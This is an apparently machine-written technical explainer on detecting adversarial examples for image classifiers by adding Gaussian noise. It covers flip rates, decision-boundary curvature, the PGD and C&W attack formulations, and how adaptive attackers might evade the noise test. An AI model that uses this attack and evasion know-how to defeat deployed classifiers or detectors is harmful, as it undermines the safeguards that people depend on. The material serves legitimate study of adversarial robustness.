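# Gaussian noise as a test for adversarial examples, and the effect of noise in training

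## Adversarial examples, random noise and the proposed test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs so little that a person could hardly see the difference, and a neural network labelled every one an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

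One proposed way to detect adversarial examples needs only random noise. The test adds Gaussian noise to the input (an independent draw from a bell curve for every pixel value), has the classifier label the result, and repeats this several times with fresh noise. It accepts the input if the label stays the same and treats repeated changes as a sign of tampering. This relies on the empirical claim that noise usually doesn't change the label of an ordinary image but often changes the label of an adversarial one.

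The quantity behind the test is the noise stability of an input $x$, the probability that its label survives noise of a given size:

$$s_\sigma(x) = \Pr\left[\,C(x+\eta) = C(x)\,\right], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. The flip rate is one minus the noise stability, and the share of noisy copies whose label changes is an estimate of the flip rate. With a hundred copies, the standard error is about five percentage points for a flip rate near one half. The test compares the label of each noisy copy with the classifier's own label for $x$, so it can be run without knowing what the picture really shows. For the same reason, it does not test whether the label is correct. The classifier may mislabel a clean input (one that nobody has altered to fool it), and the input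 can still pass with a flip rate of zero.

### Labels, regions and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The Inception v3 network takes photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection at 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers each. Pixel values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity).

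The network uses these numbers to compute one score for each class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The label is the class with the largest logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, or their log-odds. A difference of 10 makes one class about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

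Every possible CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier assigns a label to every point, including the overwhelming majority that look like static. The points that share a label make up that class's region. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the decision boundary between two classes as the set of points where the two logits are equal. The depth of an input is its distance to the nearest boundary of its region, which is also the length of the smallest change that alters its label. Depth is only loosely related to logit lead. In a linear classifier, the depth is the lead divided by the rate at which the lead shrinks with distance, so a classifier whose lead shrinks quickly can be very confident about a point right next to a boundary.

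Two definitions of distance are in common use. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number. The two can rank a pair of changes in opposite orders. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both definitions. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is barely visible, gives an $L_\infty$ distance of only 0.031 but an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Neither distance accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they use both.

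### Two families of attack

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most thoroughly wrong answer it can get within a set limit on the change. The usual example is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the many-step form of an older one-step method. The attacker picks a budget $\varepsilon$ and a loss $L$, typically the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the true class $y$ falls. With an $L_\infty$ budget, each step is

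$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and then the projection $\Pi$ limits each value's total change from the original to $\varepsilon$. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and changes the pixel values to lower the loss for that label.

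Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used 20 such steps with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. These were the smallest budgets at which almost every attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut a seven-layer network's accuracy from 93.8% to 3.91%. The attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until the steps run out, so it may well finish some way past the boundary.

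A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong label. The attacks of Szegedy and colleagues were of this kind, and the version that became standard is Carlini and Wagner's, usually "C&W". For a target class $t$ it solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The left-hand term penalises distance. The right-hand term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes, and it keeps falling as the target's relative score rises, until the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the right-hand term relative to the left. If $c$ is too small, the attack barely changes the input and the label stays correct; if it is too large, the attack changes the input more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore find $c$ by binary search, with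 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

The result of the noise test depends heavily on the attack's confidence setting, $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$, the value in Carlini and Wagner's original experiments, the attack's objective does not reward any lead for the target class. The attack therefore stops just past the decision boundary, where random noise can easily change the label back. A higher $\kappa$ gives the target class a larger lead but requires a larger change to the input. In a later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call the two kinds of output low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples. A detector that catches C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$ has been tested at the setting that leaves them closest to the boundary.

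### How large the noise is

People tend to picture Gaussian noise as a small disturbance, and per pixel it is. Its total length is another matter. With $d$ independent values of standard deviation $\sigma$, the squares add up to about $d\sigma^2$, so the $L_2$ length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is 55.4, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.5. It hardly varies, either: the standard deviation of the length is about 0.07, because so many independent draws average out. (Clipping noisy pixels back to the range 0 to 1 shortens it somewhat.)

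On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an $L_2$ length of about 5.5. An $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of at most 1.74, less than a third of that. Carlini and Wagner report a mean $L_2$ length of 0.169 for their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about one thirty-third of the noise's length if their pixels span the same range. The noise would be as short as the longest change PGD can make within the 8/255 limit only if $\sigma$ were also 8/255. On a 299-pixel ImageNet photograph, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an $L_2$ length of about 52, compared with at most 4.1 for an $L_\infty$ change of 2/255.

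So the test changes the image much more than the attacker did, yet relies on a clean image keeping its label. This is reasonable only because almost none of a random change is in the direction of the nearest boundary, whereas the attacker's change is designed to point that way.

Classifiers tolerate random noise only up to a point. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that image classifiers also perform worse than humans on noisy images, and they present evidence that this weakness and the adversarial one are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that large random noise may undo some of the smallest attacks but significantly reduces accuracy. The test therefore needs a $\sigma$ large enough to change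 the labels of adversarial images but small enough to preserve those of clean images, and such a value may not exist for a given network.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the network's internals and can compute the gradients that PGD and C&W require. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can often succeed by training a substitute network and attacking that instead. Both terms describe access to the classifier, but when testing a detector, it matters more whether the attacker knows the detector exists.

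Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but no knowledge of the defence, and "white-box" for one who knows both. Roth and colleagues, however, call their default attack white-box even though it is ordinary PGD against the classifier. A high detection rate against "white-box attacks" can therefore refer to attacks made with knowledge of the detector or to attacks on the classifier alone.

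The less ambiguous term is "adaptive attack", which means an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Against the noise test, an adaptive attacker would look for an image that is given the wrong label and keeps it when noise is added. The attacker cannot know which random noise the detector will draw, but can average over draws of the same kind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of proposed defences whose inventors tried any adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Older detection figures mostly come from attacks designed without knowledge of the detector.

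### Why one rate is not enough

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful. The table applies five pairs of rates to an invented stream of 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. The first two detectors are deliberately useless. The rates in the other three rows come from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of published detectors, none of which adds noise to the image.

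| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Adversarial inputs flagged (of 100) | Clean inputs flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every input | 100% | 100% | 100 | 9,900 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 4,950 |
| Network trained on adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 70 | 3,960 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 81 | 2,772 |
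| Dropout test, MNIST digits, weak attacks only | 96% | under 1% | 96 | under 99 |

The detection rate is 81%, but only about one alarm in 35 is genuine. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that standard is lenient where attacks are rare, because up to half of the alarms could be false, as in the last row.

The noise test's rates of false alarms and missed adversarial examples both depend on how many label changes trigger an alarm. Suppose a clean image's label changes on 2% of noisy copies, and the detector draws 20 copies. If one change triggers an alarm, the detector flags that image 33% of the time. If it takes three changes, the detector flags the image 0.7% of the time, but it also misses adversarial examples whose labels change only occasionally.

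### How tolerance of noise became a test

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", also tested random noise. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. They inferred that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They added noise only to clean images, and nobody was yet using the result for detection.

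Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to both images in 125 pairs, each made up of an original and its adversarial version. They drew 100 noisy copies of each image, at noise levels scaled to the size of the adversarial change, and counted how many kept their label, which gives the flip rate. The originals were much more stable. The adversarial pockets were still fairly large, since the noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change to move images completely out of them. On ImageNet, either nearly all of an image's copies kept the label or nearly all lost it, which would help a test that uses only a few copies.

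By then noise looked like a possible remedy. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports a "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that a transformation makes harmless. For blur, noise and JPEG compression, this rate could reach 80–90% against attacks that take many steps, but no transformation reached 100%. In 2017 Feinman and colleagues used randomness inside the network to detect adversarial examples. They switched off random units (dropout) and flagged inputs whose predictions varied from run to run. Carlini and Wagner attacked this detector and nine others, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction left.

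In 2019, two groups returned to adding noise to the image. Roth and colleagues proposed noise as a "probing instrument" and measured how it shifts the log-odds between classes. Yu and colleagues rejected an input if its class probabilities changed too much when noise was added. They paired this with a second check because they expected an attacker who knew about the first to get past it. *CausAdv*, a 2024 paper on detection, still cites the assumption behind both methods, that natural images withstand random noise.

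## Why noise changes some labels and not others

Start with two classes and a flat boundary between them. An input lies at depth $m$, and $u$ is the direction of length one that leads straight to the boundary. Gaussian noise $\eta$ then moves the input. The label changes exactly when the noise carries the input further than $m$ in direction $u$, because any other movement runs parallel to the boundary and gets no closer to it. The movement in direction $u$ is $u\cdot\eta$, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws. The sum is itself Gaussian, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however many pixels the image has. The flip rate is therefore

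$$1-s_\sigma(x) = \Pr[u\cdot\eta > m] = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a clean input at depth 1.0 is two standard deviations from the boundary, so noise flips its label 2.3% of the time. A minimum-distance attack might move the input only 0.05 past the boundary, a tenth of a standard deviation, where the flip rate is 46%. If the attacker keeps going until the input is 1.0 past the boundary, the flip rate falls back to 2.3%. On a flat boundary, the flip rate depends only on the depth and the noise level, not on which class is correct, so an adversarial example at depth 1.0 passes the noise test as often as a clean input at the same depth.

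The same formula shows why the test needs noise that is neither too weak nor too strong:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Flip rate at depth 0.05 | Flip rate at depth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1 | 31% | effectively 0 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 49% | 31% |

No flip rate in the table can exceed 50%, because half of all noise draws point away from a flat boundary and never cross it, however long they are. A flip rate well above 50% is therefore evidence that the boundary is not flat.

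### Why long noise can be harmless

On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 27.7, but it moves the input only about 0.5 towards or away from the boundary. The rest of the noise lies in the other 3,071 dimensions, which is why the clean input in the example above keeps its label 97.7% of the time. A random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular (typically about 89 degrees) to any direction chosen in advance, including the attacker's.

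Fawzi and colleagues proved this as a theorem in their 2016 paper. They considered how far one must move from an input along a random line, in either direction, before the label changes. With a flat boundary, this distance is the depth divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and $u$. The cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the distance is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ times the depth. For their ImageNet network, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400. This is why random noise must be plainly visible to change the label, while the smallest adversarial change is invisible.

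They also studied a mixture of random and deliberate changes. The attacker receives $k$ random directions and looks for the shortest successful change within them. The length of this change is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the depth, so an attacker who can use a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the best possible one. A change of that length may still be hard to see. A classifier's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates noise that is even slightly aimed.

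The theorem extends to curved boundaries if they are flat enough. To measure flatness, the 2016 paper uses the largest radius $R$ such that a ball of that radius fits against the boundary at every point, on both sides. A flat boundary has an infinite $R$. The condition is

$$\frac{m}{R} \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{k}{d},$$

and it has to hold for the boundary with every class that comes reasonably close to the input. The constant $\zeta$ is close to 1 when $k$ is at least about 250, but much larger for a single random line. Even with $\zeta = 1$, a single line on CIFAR-10 would require a radius more than 15,000 times the depth.

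The condition is so strict because sideways movement is harmless only if it leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. Noise moves the input sideways by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A boundary of radius $R$ bends by about $s^2/2R$ over a sideways distance $s$, so it bends by about $\sigma^2 d/2R$ over the distance the noise moves the input. This bend grows with the number of dimensions, but the movement towards the boundary does not, so a curve too slight to notice in a picture can greatly affect whether noise changes the label.

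Fawzi and colleagues checked the $\sqrt{d/k}$ rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For values of $k$ from $d$ down to $d/100$, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. $R$ is hard to calculate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices instead. The boundary between any two classes looked almost straight in these slices, and curvature estimated from some of them met the condition for $k = d/1000$. A single random line, the case closest to the noise test, requires a flatter boundary than $k = d/1000$ does.

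### From error rate to distance

Ford and colleagues ran the flip formula backwards. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a correctly classified image, and the boundary is flat, then the nearest error is at distance

$$m = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image, while the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. In three dimensions the noisy copies would be only about 0.17 away, which is usually closer than the nearest error. Raising the dimension moves the noisy copies further out but doesn't change the distance to the nearest error. The noisy copies lie near the surface of a sphere centred on the image. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off just 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre.

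Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the line the formula predicts. This also held roughly for networks trained with noise, although the distances were larger. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

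One of their CIFAR-10 examples shows the components of the noise separately. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of an image's noisy copies. The formula gives a distance of 0.11 to the nearest error, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the mislabelled copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging mostly cancels the sideways movements, which differ from copy to copy, but keeps the movement towards the boundary, which all the copies share.

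The estimate from noise is less accurate in other cases. In a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies, which gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. A targeted attack reached that boundary at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at a distance of 0.024, so a low error rate for one class does not rule out a much closer boundary with another.

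Ford and colleagues also give a result that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. Let $E$ be any set of errors that noise hits with probability $\mu$, and expand it by adding every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The expanded set has probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\right),$$

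with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a plane. Any other shape has more surface for its probability and expands faster. Setting the expression equal to one half shows that at least half of all noisy copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, for any $\mu$ below one half. This is the same distance as before, but now it is a guaranteed upper limit. For half the noisy copies to be more than 5 away from any error at $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$.

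The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. In principle, errors could fill a thin shell where the noisy copies lie and leave a wide error-free region around the clean image. Conclusions about the clean image rely on the flat-boundary formula, which has empirical support but does not always fit. An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, yet its accuracy in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network violating the assumption that the boundary is roughly flat.

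### Where the flat picture fails

Distance to the nearest boundary can't fully explain why noise changes some labels and not others. C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$ are closer to a boundary than clean images are, more or less by construction, but Roth and colleagues found that PGD examples on CIFAR-10 are farther away on average. They moved in a straight line from each clean image to its adversarial version and found that the logits of the two classes crossed 43% of the way along, on average, so more than half of the attacker's change came after the label had switched. They then measured the distance to the nearest boundary with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across, and refined the result with a binary search. The mean $L_2$ distance was 0.37 for the adversarial images and 0.27 for the clean ones.

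Noise affected the adversarial images more than the clean ones, even though the adversarial images were slightly deeper. At any given $\sigma$, the flat formula gives a higher flip rate for shallower inputs, so with these mean depths the noise test would flag the clean images instead. When Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise to an adversarial image, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class.

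Minimum-distance attacks are also a problem for the flat-boundary picture. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) generated PGD and C&W examples as close as possible to the originals, which reduced accuracy to zero. They then perturbed these images in several ways, including with Gaussian noise. At the best noise level, accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. If the boundary were flat, noise would return an adversarial example just past it to the true class at most half the time, so accuracy could not have risen above 50%. The true class must therefore occupy well over half of the space around these examples.

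### The shape of the region

A boundary can bend in two ways as seen from an input. It can wrap around the input, as the inside of a bowl does, or it can bend away, as the outside of a ball does. In the first case, sideways movement brings the input closer to the boundary; in the second, it takes the input further away. Let $c$ be the boundary's average curvature over all sideways directions, positive where it wraps around the input and negative where it bends away. Adding the average bend to the earlier calculation gives, approximately,

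$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{m - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(d-1)\,c}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first kind of curvature acts like a loss of depth, and the second acts like extra depth. The formula works best when the curvature is spread over many directions. If most of it is in a few directions, the bend varies a lot from one noise draw to the next.

Very little curvature is needed for noise to flip the adversarial image's label far more often than the clean one's. With Roth and colleagues' mean depths and $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, flat boundaries would give flip rates of 0.35% for the clean image and 0.01% for the adversarial one. Suppose, for illustration, that the boundary instead bends away from the clean image and around the adversarial one, with a radius of 50 in each case, so that $c$ is $-0.02$ and $0.02$. This has about the same effect as adding 0.31 to the clean image's depth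 and subtracting 0.31 from the adversarial image's. The clean image's flip rate falls to practically zero, and the adversarial image's rises to 26%. Over a sideways distance of 1, such a boundary departs from a straight line by only 0.01, so it would look straight in a two-dimensional slice.

Measurements suggest that boundaries bend in these directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examined the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two networks. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and the curvature was negative on average. For images with a small adversarial change, the average was positive, and the paper uses this difference to detect them. The sign of the curvature depends on which logit is subtracted from the other. This section uses the convention of *The geometry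 of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), in which positive curvature means that the boundary bows in towards the input.

For an example just past the boundary, the sign changes because the clean image and its adversarial version face the same piece of boundary from opposite sides. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) makes the same point about viewpoint in a different argument. If that piece bends away from the clean image, it wraps around the adversarial one, so the wrong class forms a rounded bulge pointing towards the clean image. Noise added to the clean image rarely moves it into the bulge, while noise added to a point near the bulge's tip usually moves it out.

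There is also a geometric reason to expect negative curvature at the boundary point nearest a clean image. As Paiton and colleagues note, if the boundary curves around the image at that point, its radius of curvature must exceed its distance from the image, because a tighter curve would come closer somewhere else. There is no such limit on how sharply the boundary can bend away from the image. A minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest point of the wrong class, which will often be the tip of a protrusion in that class's region.

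In their 2017 experiments, Fawzi and colleagues also looked for paths that connect an ordinary ImageNet photograph to an adversarial image with the same label and stay within that label's region. They found one for each of the 1,000 pairs they tried. The "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues inferred may therefore be thin extensions of large regions rather than separate regions.

Adversarial changes also lie more in the curved directions than random noise does. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 directions in which the boundary curved strongly near many different images. About 25% of the length of random noise lay in these directions, as expected by chance, compared with 60–64% for adversarial changes. Noise confined to the 200 directions caused far more errors than equally long noise that avoided them. The part of the noise that affects the label is therefore somewhat larger than the single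 component in the flat model, but still a small part of the total.

Paiton and colleagues reached a compatible result with a newer method that they say corrects earlier curvature estimates. In ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the average curvature between clean images and their adversarial versions again tended to be negative. They also found up to 50 directions, all at right angles to one another, in which the boundary was only slightly further away than at its nearest point. A single flat boundary has only one such direction. Each additional direction is another way for noise to cross the boundary, so the flat formula can underestimate the flip rate of a clean image. With 50 flat boundaries at right angles to one another, each two standard deviations of the noise away, the flip rate would be 68%, compared with 2.3% for a single boundary at that distance.

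All these curvature figures need some caution. Most of the networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* points out that the boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Researchers instead measure the curvature of a smoothed version, calculated from differences over short steps. Noise of length 5.5 crosses many flat pieces, and the curvature over that distance may not match the curvature measured over short steps.

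### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues examined the surroundings of PGD examples more directly by plotting the probability of the true class on planes through a clean image and its adversarial version. One axis of each plane followed the attacker's change, and the other a random direction at right angles to it. They averaged the plots over many random directions. The wrong class occupied a cone around the adversarial image, with the true class on both sides. Moving from the adversarial image along the random axis therefore tended to lead back towards the true class, even though the adversarial image was no closer to a boundary than a clean one.

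The class surrounding an adversarial image is usually that of the original image, which makes sense because the two images are so close. Adversarial images made with a budget of 8/255 were on average only 7.5% as far from their originals as from the nearest other image in the data, so there are few images of other classes nearby for the noise to move them towards.

The cone does not guarantee that noise will change the label. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, adding noise raised the true class's probability but never made it the most probable class on average. A PGD example can be deep enough to keep its label in most noisy copies while its logits shift noticeably towards the true class, and the log-odds test measures that shift. The C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$ have almost no depth, so in the same kind of surroundings a shift in the logits can be enough to change their label.

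### What gradients and Hessians add

Dziedzic and Krishnan approached the question through the classifier's output instead of its boundary. For a small disturbance $\eta$, the output $f$ changes by approximately

$$f(x+\eta)-f(x) \approx \eta^{\top}\nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H(x)\,\eta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Under Gaussian noise, the gradient term is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero. The Hessian term averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure how sharply the output curves in different directions. The gradient term therefore scatters the outputs, while the Hessian term can push them all the same way, just as curvature does to the boundary.

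Dziedzic and Krishnan first compared gradients, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they calculated the gradient of the loss for every class and noted which was smallest. The true class had the smallest gradient for 99% of the correctly classified clean images. For C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$, the class the network predicted had the smallest gradient in only 1% of cases. This difference is probably due more to the predicted class's small lead in these examples than to the shape of the region. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a class shrinks towards zero as the probability of that class approaches one, and the C&W attack at this setting stops while two classes are still almost equally probable. Consistent with this, Dziedzic and Krishnan found that a higher confidence setting in the attack makes the gradient for the adversarial class smaller.

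The largest Hessian eigenvalues were, on average, about ten times as large at adversarial examples as at clean images. The paper that reports this reasonably takes it as a sign that predictions for adversarial examples are less stable, but it does not show that the boundary is curved. Even when the boundary is perfectly flat, the loss has larger second derivatives near it. In the two-class case, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit lead is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. That is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.00005 at a lead of 10. The largest eigenvalue also describes only the direction in which the loss curves most, while the average effect of random noise depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues. The recovery rates above 50% are better evidence that the boundary's shape matters.

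Another experiment by Dziedzic and Krishnan shows the effects of both depth and shape. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an adversarial version of an ImageNet photograph and classified 100 noisy copies at each level. The prediction changed from the adversarial class to the true class, and then to unrelated classes once the noise was too strong for the network to recognise the picture. The greater the adversarial example's depth, the more noise it takes to reach the true class. The region around the original determines how much noise can be added before the true class is lost as well. When they moved the adversarial example further from the original, the range of noise levels that restored the true label narrowed and eventually vanished.

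## Detecting by changes in label or class probability

A noise detector does not measure an input's depth or the shape of the region around it. It measures only how the classifier's output responds to noise. The simplest version counts label changes:

1. Classify the input $x$ and record its label $C(x)$.
2. Make $n$ noisy copies of $x$, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and classify them.
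3. Count the copies whose label differs from $C(x)$.
4. Reject the input if the count reaches a threshold $k$. Otherwise return $C(x)$.

The defender chooses $k$ in advance, using clean images not used in training. To aim for a false positive rate of 1% with 1,000 such images, the defender counts the label changes for each image and takes the smallest $k$ that flags at most ten of them. This requires no adversarial examples, so the threshold does not depend on a particular attack. The threshold is only approximate, because even with 1,000 images the standard error of a measured 1% rate is about 0.3 percentage points.

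### How many copies the test needs

For an image with flip rate $q$, the number of label changes follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of an alarm is

$$\Pr[\text{alarm}] = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

The table applies this to a clean image with a flip rate of 5% and to adversarial examples with three higher flip rates. For each $n$, the threshold is the smallest that flags the clean image at most 1% of the time.

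| Copies $n$ | Threshold $k$ | Alarm at flip rate 5% (clean) | Alarm at 15% | Alarm at 30% | Alarm at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 16% | 43% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3% | 17% | 76% | 98% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Twenty noisy copies are more than enough to detect an adversarial example just past a flat boundary, where the flip rate is close to one half. With the same number of copies, the test misses about five in six adversarial examples that have a flip rate of 15%. The number of copies needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the adversarial and clean flip rates. The test needs about 100 copies to catch 90% of adversarial examples with a flip rate of 15% while flagging the clean image 1% of the time. For adversarial examples with a flip rate of 10%, it needs about 320 copies to meet the same targets.

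Finding no label changes also leaves some doubt about an image's flip rate. If the flip rate is 14%, 20 noisy copies will produce no label changes 5% of the time. With 100 copies, the same is true of a flip rate of 3%.

More copies reduce the sampling error, but they cannot separate clean and adversarial images that have the same flip rate. Suppose 2% of clean images lie close enough to a boundary to have a flip rate of 40%. With enough copies, a threshold below 40% flags nearly all of them, so the false positive rate is at least about 2%. A threshold above 40% accepts these images, but it also accepts every adversarial example with a flip rate below 40%.

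### How strong the noise should be

Raising $\sigma$ catches deeper adversarial examples but also makes clean images change label. Suppose the boundary is flat, a clean image lies at depth 1.0, an adversarial example lies at depth 0.3, and the test flags an image when at least five of its 20 noisy copies change label. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the test flags the adversarial example only 20% of the time and the clean image almost never. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it flags the adversarial example 68% of the time and the clean image still almost never. The rates for the adversarial example and the clean image are 93% and 20%, respectively, at $\sigma = 1.0$, and 98% and 79% at $\sigma = 2.0$.

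It therefore makes sense to use the strongest noise that clean images tolerate, but this limit varies greatly between networks. Yu and colleagues could use $\sigma = 0.1$ with ResNet-101 on ImageNet, but only $\sigma = 0.01$ with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the lower limit to training without data augmentation and on less varied images, and they advise against using their detector where clean images tolerate so little noise. With $\sigma = 0.01$, even an adversarial example only 0.05 past a flat boundary would be five standard deviations from it, so the noise would almost never change its label.

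### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, use the labels of the noisy copies to replace the original label instead of rejecting the input. Their classifier draws 1,000 random points from a cube centred on the input, labels each with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. The noise is uniform rather than Gaussian, and it moves each pixel value by at most $r$ in either direction, within the permitted range of 0 to 1.

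The idea came from a small experiment on MNIST. Cao and Gong took one image of a zero and used three versions of the C&W attack to make the network classify it as each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 points around each adversarial image with $r = 0.3$. For most of the adversarial images, the network correctly labelled the majority of these points as zero.

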